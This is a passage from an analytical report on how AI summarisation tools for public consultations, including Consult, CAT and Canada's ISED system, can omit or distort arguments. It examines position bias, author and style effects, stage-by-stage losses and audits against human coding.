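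The effect is much smaller in recent models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with eight models, using 20 documents and 500 questions in each of four languages. They placed the document with the answer in five positions. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model. Most models still did somewhat worse when that document was in the middle. When two DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy varied less with position.

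Some of these gaps may be partly noise. The difference between the best and worst of five positions can't be negative, so chance alone will produce a gap. A gap of 2.1 points is only about ten questions out of 500. The gaps were often larger outside English. For DeepSeek-V4, the gap was 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic, so an agency that receives submissions in several languages should test each language.

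The pattern of positional bias also depends on how full the context window is. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments). They put a relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text, and varied the length of the text so that it filled from 6 to 100 per cent of the window.

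Accuracy was lowest for passages in the middle when the input filled up to about half the context window. Beyond that, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for those at the end stayed higher. Veseli and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. *Lost in the Middle* used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, whereas a study that did not find lower accuracy in the middle used about 100,000.

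The 5,000 pool submissions total about half a million words and would fill roughly two-thirds of a million-token window. If the same pattern holds for windows that large, the earliest submissions would be at the greatest disadvantage. In a consultation a tenth of the size, it would be the submissions in the middle. A tester therefore can't assume a result from a small trial will apply to a much larger consultation.

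### Position bias in summaries

A model that can find a mention of a gas main when asked about it might still leave it out of a summary, because an instruction to summarise 5,000 submissions does not mention gas mains. Studies of summaries are therefore more relevant than studies of question answering, but there are fewer of them and their results conflict.

*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) measured whether summaries preserve the arguments in 1,049 legal judgments, which averaged about 4,400 words. Annotators had marked the issues, reasons and conclusions. A language model broke each important argument into single facts, and a judge model checked whether the summary contained each one. The study tested eight fairly small open models. The best covered, on average, 72.5 per cent of the content of the important arguments. Depending on the model, the summaries left out 28 to 47 per cent of the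 facts and misstated 3 to 6 per cent.

To study position, Elaraby and Litman matched the wording of each summary to sentences in the judgment. The sentences that matched AI summaries clustered at the beginning and end, again forming a U. Summaries written by people did not follow this pattern. Coverage also tended to be lower when the important arguments came later, but the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.21, so position accounted for about 2 to 5 per cent of the variation in coverage.

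Of these two findings, the negative correlations are the weaker evidence of a loss in the middle. A correlation of this kind detects only a steady rise or fall, so a perfectly symmetrical U would give a correlation of zero. The negative correlations suggest that early arguments have an advantage, but they provide little information about how the middle compares with the end.

The researchers didn't move the arguments in this study either, so what looks like an effect of position may have another cause. Judgments tend to raise the issues early and state the conclusion late, and models covered conclusions better than other kinds of argument. This was still true among judgments whose arguments were concentrated near the beginning or near the end. Models may therefore draw on the end of a judgment partly because the conclusion is there. In a second set of 40 scientific articles, position had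 little consistent effect on coverage.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) varied the order of the source articles. The study used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, each with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The articles in each set were of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words for each of the six possible orders of each set, for a total of 240.

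Ma compared each overview with its source articles in three ways:

| Measure | What it compares | Effect of coming first |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning, from embeddings | Higher for all three kinds of article |
| ROUGE-L | Shared sequences of words | No significant effect |
| SummaC | Whether the article supports the overview's statements | No significant effect |

An article's position accounted for about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in BERTScore. The second and third positions did not differ significantly. Ma suggests that the model adopts the vocabulary and framing of the first article. If so, the overview may lean towards that article in tone without leaving out any argument from the others. BERTScore can't distinguish a shift in tone from an omission, so the study is good evidence that order affects the text but weak evidence that it causes omissions.

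Ma does not describe running the same order more than once. The statistical test allows for some random variation between overviews, but without repeats it is hard to say how much of the change in a single overview came from the order. It is also unclear how many submissions would count as "first" in a consultation. Officials could ignore an advantage that went only to the first of 5,000 submissions, but an advantage for the first third would benefit more than 1,600 people.

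*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the order of opinions had no meaningful effect on how well summaries represented them. The researchers had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarise the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on AI's effect on people's lives. They divided each list into groups of 20 consecutive opinions and averaged the representation scores in each group. The averages fluctuated without rising or falling consistently. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists sensitivity to input order among its findings. The analysis deserves more weight than the introduction, which may be out of date.

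### Why the results on order differ

The difference between single arguments and average scores could explain much of the conflict. Suppose a submission near either end of the input has a 60 per cent chance of getting its argument into the summary, and one in the middle has a 40 per cent chance. If only one person makes an argument, its position can change its chance of inclusion by 20 percentage points. But if ten people make the argument, five near the ends and five in the middle, and each has an independent chance, the probability that all ten fail is 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁵, or less than 0.1 per cent, so the position of any one submission hardly matters.

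Most opinions about tariffs probably make points that many other people make. If someone in the middle of the list says that tariffs raise prices, their opinion will get a good score even if the model ignored the middle, because people at the beginning and end said the same thing. A strong bias against rare arguments in the middle could therefore leave the average scores almost unchanged.

The averages would also hide a few individual losses. If a represented opinion scores 0.75 and an absent one 0.25, losing one more opinion from a group of 20 lowers the group's average by only 0.025. The weak agreement between DeliberationBank's judge model and people's ratings adds noise. The researchers also looked for a consistent rise or fall, and a U-shaped pattern is neither, although a pronounced U should have been visible in their graphs.

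The kind of text may matter too. An article or judgment often states its main points in its opening and conclusion, whereas opinion number 500 in a list of 1,000 has no special role. But order can also affect summaries of short texts. Ma cites a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect could favour whichever dialect group came first. A consultation that lists submissions campaign by campaign would be more like those sorted tweets than a random list. This suggests that random ordering may spread the bias among groups without protecting a rare argument that happens to land in a bad position.

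The studies also tested different models, so a difference between models could explain part of the conflict. To separate these explanations, a tester could plant the same argument at ten positions in the 1,000 tariff opinions and have each of the models from the three studies summarise them. If GPT-5-mini dropped the argument more often in the middle, the original averages hid the bias. If Gemini did but GPT-5-mini didn't, the difference between models would be the more likely explanation.

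### Proposed causes of position bias

Two features of how language models process text could together produce the U-shaped pattern. In most models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the beginning of the input can influence everything that follows. Many models also represent position in a way that tends to weaken the links between distant tokens, which favours the end of the input because it is closest to where the model starts writing. The studies above are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because none of them examined a model's internal workings.

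Veseli and colleagues suggest that training data may also lead models to neglect the middle of shorter inputs, because the models trained mostly on short texts or because short texts are more likely to put important information at the beginning and end. They did not test this hypothesis.

Better evidence suggests that models fail mainly at finding the relevant passage rather than reasoning about it. Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a simpler one about a fact stated in the text. When a model got the simple question right, its accuracy on the harder one varied little with the passage's position, but when it got the simple question wrong, accuracy on the harder one dropped noticeably for passages in the middle. This is a correlation, but the researchers made the questions in each set equally complex, so the successes are unlikely to have been just easier cases.

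Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it reasoned at length. In 28 per cent of them, the ordinary version had failed to identify the most relevant document, and in 38 per cent it had failed to reconcile conflicting ones. The cause of the rest was unclear. Extra reasoning may help partly because it gives the model another chance to find what it missed. It is uncertain whether this helps with summaries, since the model has no question to guide the search.

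### The length of a submission

A tester can measure the effect of length by putting the same argument in a short submission and a long one. For example, the fire service's point about the care home could appear in a 60-word email and in a 2,000-word letter. The rest of the letter should be irrelevant to the decision, because extra evidence would make the argument stronger as well as the text longer. The point should also appear at the same relative place in both, so that the test doesn't also measure the effect of position.

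The test should count arguments rather than submissions. Suppose every argument has a 30 per cent chance of surviving into the summary, regardless of the submission's length. A submission with one argument then has a 30 per cent chance of being represented, while a submission with ten has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one in. The longer submission seems to be favoured even though every argument had the same chance. Spangher and colleagues had to allow for a similar effect when they compared AI-written comments with real ones, since a longer comment contains more claims and is more likely to match something.

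Direct evidence on length is scarce. Elaraby and Litman found that the length of an argument explained part of the difference in how well models covered issues, reasons and conclusions. This finding concerns the length of the argument, not of the document around it. In a consultation, the two could have opposite effects, because a summary may be more likely to include an argument explained at length but less likely to include one surrounded by ten pages of other material.

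### Authorship and writing style

An authorship test changes who appears to have written a submission and keeps the text the same. It should measure whether the argument still appears in the summary, because there may be good reason to describe different authors differently. A claim about fire engines carries more weight from the fire service than from an anonymous resident, so officials would want to know the source, but they need to see the argument in either case.

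*When "Government-Approved" LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, an abstract from a 2025 workshop at the AI conference NeurIPS, makes the strongest claims about authorship. It describes a test using 10,000 comments on US federal rules and models available through cloud services that the government has certified as secure. The models summarise each comment first with no information about its author, and then with the author described as having different ages, genders, levels of education, political affiliations and locations.

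According to the abstract, "initial testing" found systematic bias. Phrases such as "She urges" appeared only for women, and the models averaged below 0.5 on an index where 1 means that demographic details make no difference, which the abstract takes to mean that models represent citizens at "less than half of parity". The abstract is best read as a plan with some early observations. It doesn't explain how to calculate the index, how many of the 10,000 comments the initial testing covered, or how much identical runs differed. Identical runs might also score below 1, so the figure means little without their scores for comparison.

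A later study with a similar design reports full results. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, took 182 comments on two US environmental rules, removed details that identified the commenters, and added a name and an occupation to each. The names suggested different races and genders, and the occupation was either financial analyst or street vendor. Eight models produced over 106,000 summaries, including some of comments with no identity attached, for comparison.

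Only occupation had a consistent effect. When a comment was attributed to a street vendor, its summary was about 1 per cent less similar in meaning to the original and used language about 0.7 school grades simpler. The gap in similarity appeared in all eight models, ranging from roughly 0.9 per cent for Google's Gemini models to 1.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude models. Gender had no detectable effect, and the apparent effects of race depended on which names the researchers used.

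Kim and colleagues also repeated the procedure five times for 20 of the comments to check how much identical runs varied. The similarity scores had a reliability of 0.88, where 1 would mean that repeated runs agreed perfectly. The scores varied even though the models were on their most predictable setting, so repeats are still needed at that setting.

A 1 per cent difference in average similarity could mean that most summaries were slightly vaguer or that a few had lost something important. In at least one case, a model summarised a comment in detail when no author was given, but wrote "No further substantive feedback was provided" when the same comment was attributed to a street vendor. The study doesn't show how often this happened, because it measured similarity with embeddings and did not check individual arguments. Some of the gap might also arise because summaries repeat the occupation,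 and "street vendor" may be further in meaning from a comment about emissions than "financial analyst" is. A tester could check this by deleting names and occupations from the summaries before comparing them.

The models summarised each comment separately, so the comments did not compete for space. In a summary of thousands of comments, a slight preference could decide which of two rare arguments is included, or much larger influences such as prevalence could outweigh it. Real submissions also reveal more about their authors than a name and a job title. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found significant race and gender problems in summaries of people's life stories, including an emphasis on work for Black women and on leisure for white women. Life stories are far more personal than most comments on regulations, but some submissions to health or housing consultations are nearly as personal.

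The NeurIPS abstract claims that models infer education from writing style and favour professional language. Kim and colleagues found only limited support for this. Adding about two spelling and grammar mistakes per 100 words to the weaker comments had a negligible effect on the summaries. Comments with clearer arguments and richer vocabulary received summaries closer to the original, but nobody varied these features while keeping the argument fixed, so well-argued comments may just be easier to summarise.

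To test style directly, a tester could write each argument in both plain and formal language and check with experts that the meaning is the same. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), models decided how to compensate people who had complained to a US financial regulator. Writing style had a small average effect, but rewording the same complaint often changed the amount of money awarded. An average can hide these changes, so the paper recommends reporting the average gap and the instability of individual decisions separately.

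Wording can affect which arguments a summary includes even when the average gap between styles is zero. Suppose a tester writes each of 100 arguments in two styles, and 50 survive in each style. For 30 of the arguments, only one version survives. If two runs on the same text disagree about 12 of the 100 arguments, chance explains roughly 12 of the 30, and the wording probably explains the other 18.

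## Finding the stage at which arguments are lost

If the summary of the swimming pool consultation leaves out the deed, the council needs to know at which stage the argument was lost. Staff may have set aside the letters that mentioned the deed because they answered none of the official questions. The tool may have had no theme for the argument, or it may have had one and failed to assign the letters to it. Or the official who drafted the summary may have seen the argument and cut it for length. Each fault needs a different fix, and the council can't identify the fault by checking only the finished summary.

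### Logging each argument

To find where arguments are lost, the tester takes the arguments in the inventory, or a set of planted ones, and records which remain after each stage.

| Stage | The argument survives if |
|---|---|
| Filtering | at least one submission that makes it stays in the data |
| Theme generation | a theme on the list expresses its reason as well as its topic |
| Theme mapping | the tool assigns at least one of those submissions to that theme |
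| Merging | the combined theme or summary still expresses it |
| Final drafting | the published text expresses it |

Few systems separate all five stages. A tool that counts themes usually merges similar themes before it assigns submissions to them, and a tool that writes prose may merge summaries without listing themes. Consult's software makes this kind of log practical. According to PyPI's *ThemeFinder*, a page in the public index of Python software, the package drafts themes from batches of responses, combines overlapping themes, standardises their wording and can then cut the list to a target number. It maps responses to themes only after that. It also outputs its intermediate results, so a tester can see whether an argument was missing from the first list or was dropped at a later step.

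A stage's survival rate is the number of arguments that leave it divided by the number that entered. Multiplying the rates gives overall survival. Suppose filtering keeps 95 per cent of arguments, theme generation 90, theme mapping 85 and drafting 90:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.65

No stage looks alarming, yet only about 131 of 200 arguments reach the summary.

The tester should follow the same arguments through every stage. Testing each stage on a new set of arguments and multiplying the average survival rates can give the wrong overall rate, because an argument that is hard for one stage to preserve is probably hard for the next. Suppose half the arguments are common and always survive, while the rare half survive the four stages at rates of 90, 80, 70 and 80 per cent. The average rates are then 95, 90, 85 and 90 per cent, which multiply to 65 per cent, but 70 per cent of the arguments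 survive all four stages. Only 40 per cent of the rare arguments do, which can't be seen from either overall figure.

Filtering can remove arguments before a model reads anything. When the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consulted on changes to disability benefits in 2025, it asked no question about some of the most disputed proposals, according to Benefits and Work's *Green paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics*. Of 47,983 replies, 14,763 answered the department's own questions and another 33,200 came through surveys written by three other organisations. An analysis limited to the official questions would have discarded 69 per cent of the replies, and with them most of what people wrote about the proposals the department hadn't asked about. The department did run Consult on some of the outside replies, which answered three questions from an outside campaign.

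### The Scottish evaluation of Consult

The best public data on theme mapping come from a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested Consult on the responses for the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). Consult generated themes from all the responses, and Scottish Government staff edited the list over several rounds. Consult then mapped each answer to the agreed themes. Six expert reviewers divided the answers between them, reviewed the themes Consult had assigned to each one, and changed any they disagreed with.

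The evaluation treats the reviewers' final labels as correct and scores Consult against them with F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer wants A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. Makinson and colleagues calculated F1 for each answer, leaving out answers with no themes, and averaged the results. Consult's average was 0.76, and reviewers left its labels unchanged for 60 per cent of answers. In an earlier test on another consultation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes 62 per cent of the time.

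F1 gives equal weight to a missed theme and a wrongly added one. A tool with 95 per cent precision and 63 per cent recall would score 0.76, and so would a tool with those figures reversed, although the first would miss far more of what people wrote. Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, which suggests that Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly added them.

Two further labels covered answers that fitted no theme. "No Reason Given" meant that the person had not clearly explained their view, and "Other" meant that they had given a reason the list didn't cover. Consult used "Other" 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had treated an unlisted reason as no reason. Makinson and colleagues write that Consult "struggled to identify missing themes".

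### Recall for each theme

The evaluation doesn't report recall by theme, but readers can calculate it from the figures for Question 2. Consult assigned theme A to 318 answers and the reviewers removed it from 84, which leaves 234 on which Consult and the reviewers agreed. The reviewers' total for A was 250, so recall was 234 ÷ 250, or 94 per cent.

| Theme | Answers the reviewers assigned to it | Of these, answers Consult had found | Recall |
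|---|---|---|---|
| B | 329 | 259 | 79% |
| A | 250 | 234 | 94% |
| C | 142 | 107 | 75% |
| E | 74 | 57 | 77% |
| F | 71 | 42 | 59% |
| D | 62 | 48 | 77% |
| G | 57 | 36 | 63% |
| I | 21 | 13 | 62% |
| H | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| J | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All | 1,028 | 812 | 79% |

Recall was highest for A, the theme Consult assigned most often, and lowest for J, the rarest. H doesn't fit this pattern, but the counts for the rarest themes are too small to support much. Consult found 5 of the 10 answers that belonged to J, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. Grouping the themes gives firmer evidence. Consult found 83 per cent of the answers in the three most common themes and 69 per cent of those in the other seven. A's high recall also has a drawback, since Consult applied that theme too freely and reviewers rejected it in more than a quarter of cases.

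These figures count mentions of a theme, not the arguments that survive. Poor recall distorts the counts for common arguments and can omit rare ones entirely. If Consult has a 50 per cent chance of finding each mention, a theme with ten mentions will almost certainly still appear in the results, but with too low a count. An argument that only one person makes has a 50 per cent chance of being missing from its theme.

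### What theme rankings conceal

Makinson and colleagues' main finding is that Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes almost identically. On Question 2, no theme's rank differed by more than one place. Both put the same three themes at the top, although Consult put A first and the reviewers put B first. Across the six questions, the average difference in rank ranged from 0.4 to 1.25 places, and the largest difference for any theme was five.

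A ranking of themes can stay the same even when many answers are missed. Consult found 33 fewer answers for theme C than the reviewers did, but C stayed third because the next theme was far behind. Theme J was last in both rankings and would still have been last if Consult had missed all ten of its mentions. A theme that never got onto the list isn't ranked, so the 793 uses of "Other" can't affect the comparison.

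The evaluators have a reasonable case for using rankings anyway, because officials usually want to know which concerns were most widespread and rarely care whether 220 or 300 people raised the top one. That is a good defence of Consult as a way to count common themes, but it doesn't apply to decisive arguments, whose importance is unrelated to their rank.

They also point out that coding is subjective. Each answer had only one reviewer, and another might have labelled it differently, so some of Consult's apparent mistakes are differences of opinion. But if Consult and the reviewers differed only by chance, the reviewers should have added about as many themes as they removed. They added more than twice as many, which suggests that Consult labels more sparingly than people do.

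Their most interesting reply is about the "Other" label, which reviewers sometimes used for answers that were merely negative, or because they had overlooked an existing theme. When they went back to the answers, they also found that Consult's longer, unedited list already contained most of the themes they thought were missing, and concluded that they should have trusted that list more and changed it less. If they were right, Consult generated many of the missing themes, which were then lost when the list was shortened and staff edited it. Logging the list before it is shortened, after it is shortened and after staff edit it would show how much is lost at each step. Keeping the longer list would then be an obvious remedy.

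### Human reviewers as a baseline

Later evaluations gave Consult higher scores, and in both of them it agreed with reviewers more closely than they agreed with each other.

| Consultation | Consult against a reviewer (F1) | Reviewer against reviewer (F1) | Answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, March 2025 | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation | 60% |
| Independent Water Commission, April 2025 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 64–69% |
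| DWP, August 2025 | 0.816 | 0.710 | 73% |

The water scores come from the UK government's announcement of the results. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's list of its publications, adds that for 83 per cent of the water responses, at least one reviewer chose exactly the same themes as Consult. The list runs to June 2026, but the latest evaluation of Consult on it dates from September 2025.

In the DWP test, the largest, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). The score of 0.710 between people comes from the first phase, in which two reviewers independently checked Consult's labels on 17,000 answers. Consult's score of 0.816 comes from the second, in which one reviewer checked each of the remaining 70,738 answers. The evaluators conclude that Consult maps themes at least as well as a human process.

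That conclusion is weakened by the fact that the reviewers all started from Consult's labels. Suppose two reviewers independently edit the labels on 20 per cent of answers each. Each agrees exactly with Consult on the other 80 per cent, but both leave the labels unchanged on only 64 per cent. Unless they often make the same edits, they will agree with each other less than with Consult, however good or bad its labels are. A fair human baseline needs people who code the answers without seeing Consult's labels.

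The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes after the first. Consult's results on the outside campaign show how much the phase can matter. It scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 they scored against each other, and about 0.86 in the second. Comparing 0.86 with 0.48 would make Consult look far better than the reviewers, although it did slightly worse in the only comparison within a single phase.

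As in Scotland, DWP's reviewers added many more themes than they removed, 19,047 against 6,498. They chose "None of the above" for 4.5 per cent of answers, or about 3,200. The Incubator for AI takes this low rate as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, which seems fair. It is also encouraging that reviewers chose the option equally often for disabled and non-disabled respondents, at 4.4 per cent. But Consult did not have that option, so it could not flag an argument missing from the list. The test of rankings also excluded any theme with less than 5 per cent of the answers to a question, so a theme that 240 people raised on a question with 5,000 answers would not have counted.

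### Testing stages without showing people the answers

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tests a different tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute. The evaluation measures theme generation and theme mapping separately. In part of the testing, on 11 questions with about 9,100 responses, people listed themes and coded the responses without seeing CAT's output, which avoids the problem of shared labels.

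| What the test measured | People worked independently | People edited CAT's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human themes that CAT generated | 75% | 90% |
| Recall when mapping themes to responses | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Precision when mapping | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| F1 when mapping | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The columns cover different questions, and some of the later tests used better models, so anchoring on CAT's output explains only part of the gap. Still, the share of themes found differed by 15 points while mapping recall hardly changed, possibly because people editing a list are slow to notice what is missing.

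In the independent test, CAT generated 124 of the 165 human themes. If the missing 41 were as common as the rest, CAT would have found about two-thirds of all mentions after both stages (0.75 × 0.90). They were probably less common, so the true share may be higher. A judge model matched CAT's themes to the human ones, which adds some error. Half of CAT's themes matched no human theme, but some of those may have been real themes that people overlooked.

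In an experiment that the Department for Transport cites, Francis and colleagues (2024) ran the two stages together by having a model generate its own themes and then map responses to them. The best F1 against human coding was only 0.45. If the model missed a theme in the first stage, it could not assign any response to that theme in the second.

CAT also looks for what the department calls "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that matter to policy. When staff reviewed these in live use, the tool appeared to have found 90 per cent of them. That figure is weak evidence of how many rare arguments it missed, because the staff checked its list against a random sample of responses. The department's example suggests reading 120 of 5,000 responses, assuming that every main theme appears in at least 5 per cent of them. An argument that only one person makes has a 2.4 per cent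 chance of being in that sample.

The same data confirm that higher accuracy can accompany a worse ranking of themes. On one question, CAT's F1 was only 0.66, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. On another, its F1 was 0.71, but the correlation was 0.51, mainly because many themes were almost equally common.

CAT gives better grounds for saying that models can map themes about as well as people. On eight questions that crowd-workers had coded independently, the tool agreed with individual coders slightly more than they agreed with one another. But on the one question where two of the department's researchers had independently coded the same 50 responses, they agreed more closely than CAT did, with a kappa of 0.77 against CAT's 0.60. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Whether a model does as well as a human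 therefore depends on which humans a tester chooses, and even two careful people can agree because they overlooked the same argument.

### What repeated merging loses

Tools that write prose face a different risk, because each round of merging rewrites the output of the previous round. The number of rewrites depends on the method. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) compares merging passages one after another with merging them in pairs. The paper is about answering questions, but the same arithmetic applies to summaries. If a tool merges the first two of 64 batch summaries, adds the third to the result, and so on, it rewrites the first batch 63 times. If it instead merges them in pairs, then merges the results in pairs until one summary remains, it rewrites each batch six times.

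An argument with a 98 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite has an 89 per cent chance of surviving six of them and a 28 per cent chance of surviving 63. The one-after-another method also treats arguments unevenly, because an argument in the last batch goes through only one rewrite and so has a 98 per cent chance of surviving. This produces a position effect even if the model gives equal weight to every part of its input.

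*ConCise* (2026) explains the decay theoretically for systems that keep a running summary while they search for an answer in several rounds. Each new summary depends on the old one and the new evidence, so if a fact never comes up again, the new summary can hold no more information about it than the old one did. A record that the system only adds to, and never rewrites, avoids the decay. The argument doesn't prove that information about an early fact must shrink, since a careful rewrite could preserve it.

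In consultations, it matters a great deal whether a dropped fact comes up again. If a merge drops the argument about children's swimming lessons, the next batch will almost certainly bring it back, but the deed, which no later batch mentions, would be lost for good. Repeated merging should therefore lose mostly rare arguments, even if the model treats every argument alike.

Experiments on repeated rewriting offer only indirect support. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly fed models' output back to them, mainly by having them translate texts into other languages and back, and found that information gradually became distorted. Merging summaries could well lose more, because it requires cutting material that a translation is supposed to keep. But distorting a sentence is a different fault from omitting an argument.

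Returning to the source text when merging summaries doesn't necessarily improve coverage. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tested ways of combining summaries of long documents, including books. When source passages replaced the intermediate summaries, the merged summaries could become too specific and miss broader points. Using the summaries together with source passages preserved coverage better, and one version of this approach produced the most faithful book summaries in a manual check. The study measured coverage of a document's overall content, so it doesn't show what happens to a point that appears only once.

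*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (November 2026) describes a method that could help locate the round in which detail disappears. The method splits a text into segments of up to 200 words, has a model build a hierarchy of summaries from them, and generates multiple-choice questions at increasing levels of detail. For the pool consultation, a broad question might ask whether anyone raised a legal objection, and a detailed one might ask what the deed forbids. If a merged summary contains the answer to the first but not the second, the merge has reduced the argument to a vague mention. But the questions come from model-written summaries, so an argument missing from those summaries would have no question. A tester can avoid this by writing the questions from the argument inventory.

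### Losses in the final draft

The people who write the published summary can restore an argument that was lost earlier, as well as drop one, so a log should allow an argument to reappear at this stage. When the UK's technology department used Consult's software on a call for evidence about digital inclusion, staff still had to read all 800 responses to write the full report, according to *Insights*. With tens of thousands of responses, writers are more likely to work from the list of themes and shorten it.

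The Independent Water Commission published an interim summary in June 2025 that gave only the top three themes for each open question, with more detail to follow. The final summary in July gave five themes for the 361 people who explained why they had chosen "other" as their most important outcome. The two added themes were holistic water management and regulation and accountability, each raised by fewer than 40 of those people. The interim limit could have hidden much larger groups. The question of who should decide the water system's priorities drew 14,756 replies, and the third most common theme appeared in 23 per cent of them. The interim summary would therefore have left out a fourth theme even if 3,000 people had raised it and Consult had found and counted every one of them.

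## An audit of the official summary of Canada's AI strategy consultation

Outsiders rarely have the intermediate output needed to trace an argument through each stage, and often they can't read the submissions. Canada's consultation on its AI strategy is an exception, because ISED, the industry department, published the responses as well as its summary. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared the summary with the responses on two of the consultation's eight topics. Mahajan concluded that the summary represented respondents worse than six randomly chosen responses would have, and that it represented people who distrusted AI least well.

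### How ISED wrote the summary

The four models in ISED's system (Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages. According to ISED, outside researchers suggested using an expert task force's reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". That could help find unusual opinions that at least one of the experts shared, but probably not those that none of them had thought of.

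Some of the published text comes directly from the models and some is paraphrase, but ISED doesn't say which is which. Attard-Frost, in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, points out that ISED also did not disclose its prompts, criteria for sorting responses or procedure for human review. If an argument is missing, an outsider can't tell whether a model or a person left it out.

The report's conclusion about trust leaves out a demand recorded in its own section on public trust. That section says many respondents wanted strict regulation and penalties for companies that break the rules. The conclusion instead describes a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification standards, audits and AI literacy programs. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa,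 calls this "a rather convenient consensus". She regards those tools as little more than self-regulation unless a legal framework backs them. The conclusion mentions strict liability laws only under security.

### Geist's criticism

Scassa's colleague Michael Geist criticised the summary in February 2026, the week it came out. He focused on the pages about the task force, whose 28 members had written 32 reports. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) describes uploading the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the major themes and areas of disagreement. He compared the results with the official summary and found that the summary consistently softened the experts' advice.

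Some experts wanted to move quickly on regulation, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Geist writes that the official summary presents trust as a settled objective and largely leaves out this dispute. Some experts also argued that grants shield companies from market discipline without bringing them customers. The official pages on the task force omit this argument and mention grants only as a form of targeted investment.

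Geist's instruction may explain some of the contrast, because a model asked for disagreements will report more of them. He also compared one set of AI summaries with another, though readers can check his examples against the experts' reports. His criticism doesn't cover the public's responses, which he thought the government had not posted. ISED (2026) dates their publication to 2 February. Mahajan's audit covers those responses but not the experts' reports.

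### The coverage score

Mahajan chose two topics, "education and skills" and "safe AI and public trust". Each topic had three questions, and Mahajan joined each person's answers to them into a single text. After removing texts under five words, French responses, near-duplicates and off-topic replies, Mahajan had 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust. The official summary devotes six sentences to each topic.

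Mahajan calculated the embedding similarity between each response and each of the six sentences, and used the highest result as that person's coverage score. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The average score was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust.

The score has the usual weaknesses of embedding similarity. In Mahajan's example, a response saying that AI will destroy the teaching profession gets a middling score if the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", even though the summary arguably covers it. The score also compares a whole response with one summary sentence at a time, so someone who made five points, each of which appears in a different sentence, may not score highly against any of them.

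### Comparison with random responses

An average of 0.514 is hard to interpret without a baseline. To create one, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as a summary, and recalculated every respondent's coverage, repeating the process 2,000 times.

| Measure | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
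| Official summary compared with random | −9.1% | −8.0% |
| Wasserstein distance, official summary | 0.706 | 0.684 |
| Wasserstein distance, six random responses | 0.671 | 0.665 |

Both official summaries scored about two standard deviations below the average for random summaries. The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average. If the random scores follow a bell curve, about 2 per cent of random summaries would score that low. Mahajan reports a probability below 0.1 per cent. Either way, the gap in coverage is unlikely to be due to luck.

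The Wasserstein distance compares the whole spread of responses with the whole summary. It matches each of the six summary sentences with a sixth of the respondents, keeping the overall gap between people's views and their matched sentences as small as possible, and the distance reflects the gap that remains. A summary that devotes four sentences to a view few people hold will do badly, because those sentences must be matched with many people who hold other views. The coverage score does not penalize this, because it uses only the sentence nearest to each person.

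Higher figures are worse on this measure, and the evidence against the official summary is weaker. The education summary was 1.6 standard deviations worse than the random average, and the trust summary was only 0.8 worse. About one random summary in five would do as badly as the trust summary. Mahajan also used software to choose actual responses that minimized the distance, which reached 0.594 for education and 0.580 for trust.

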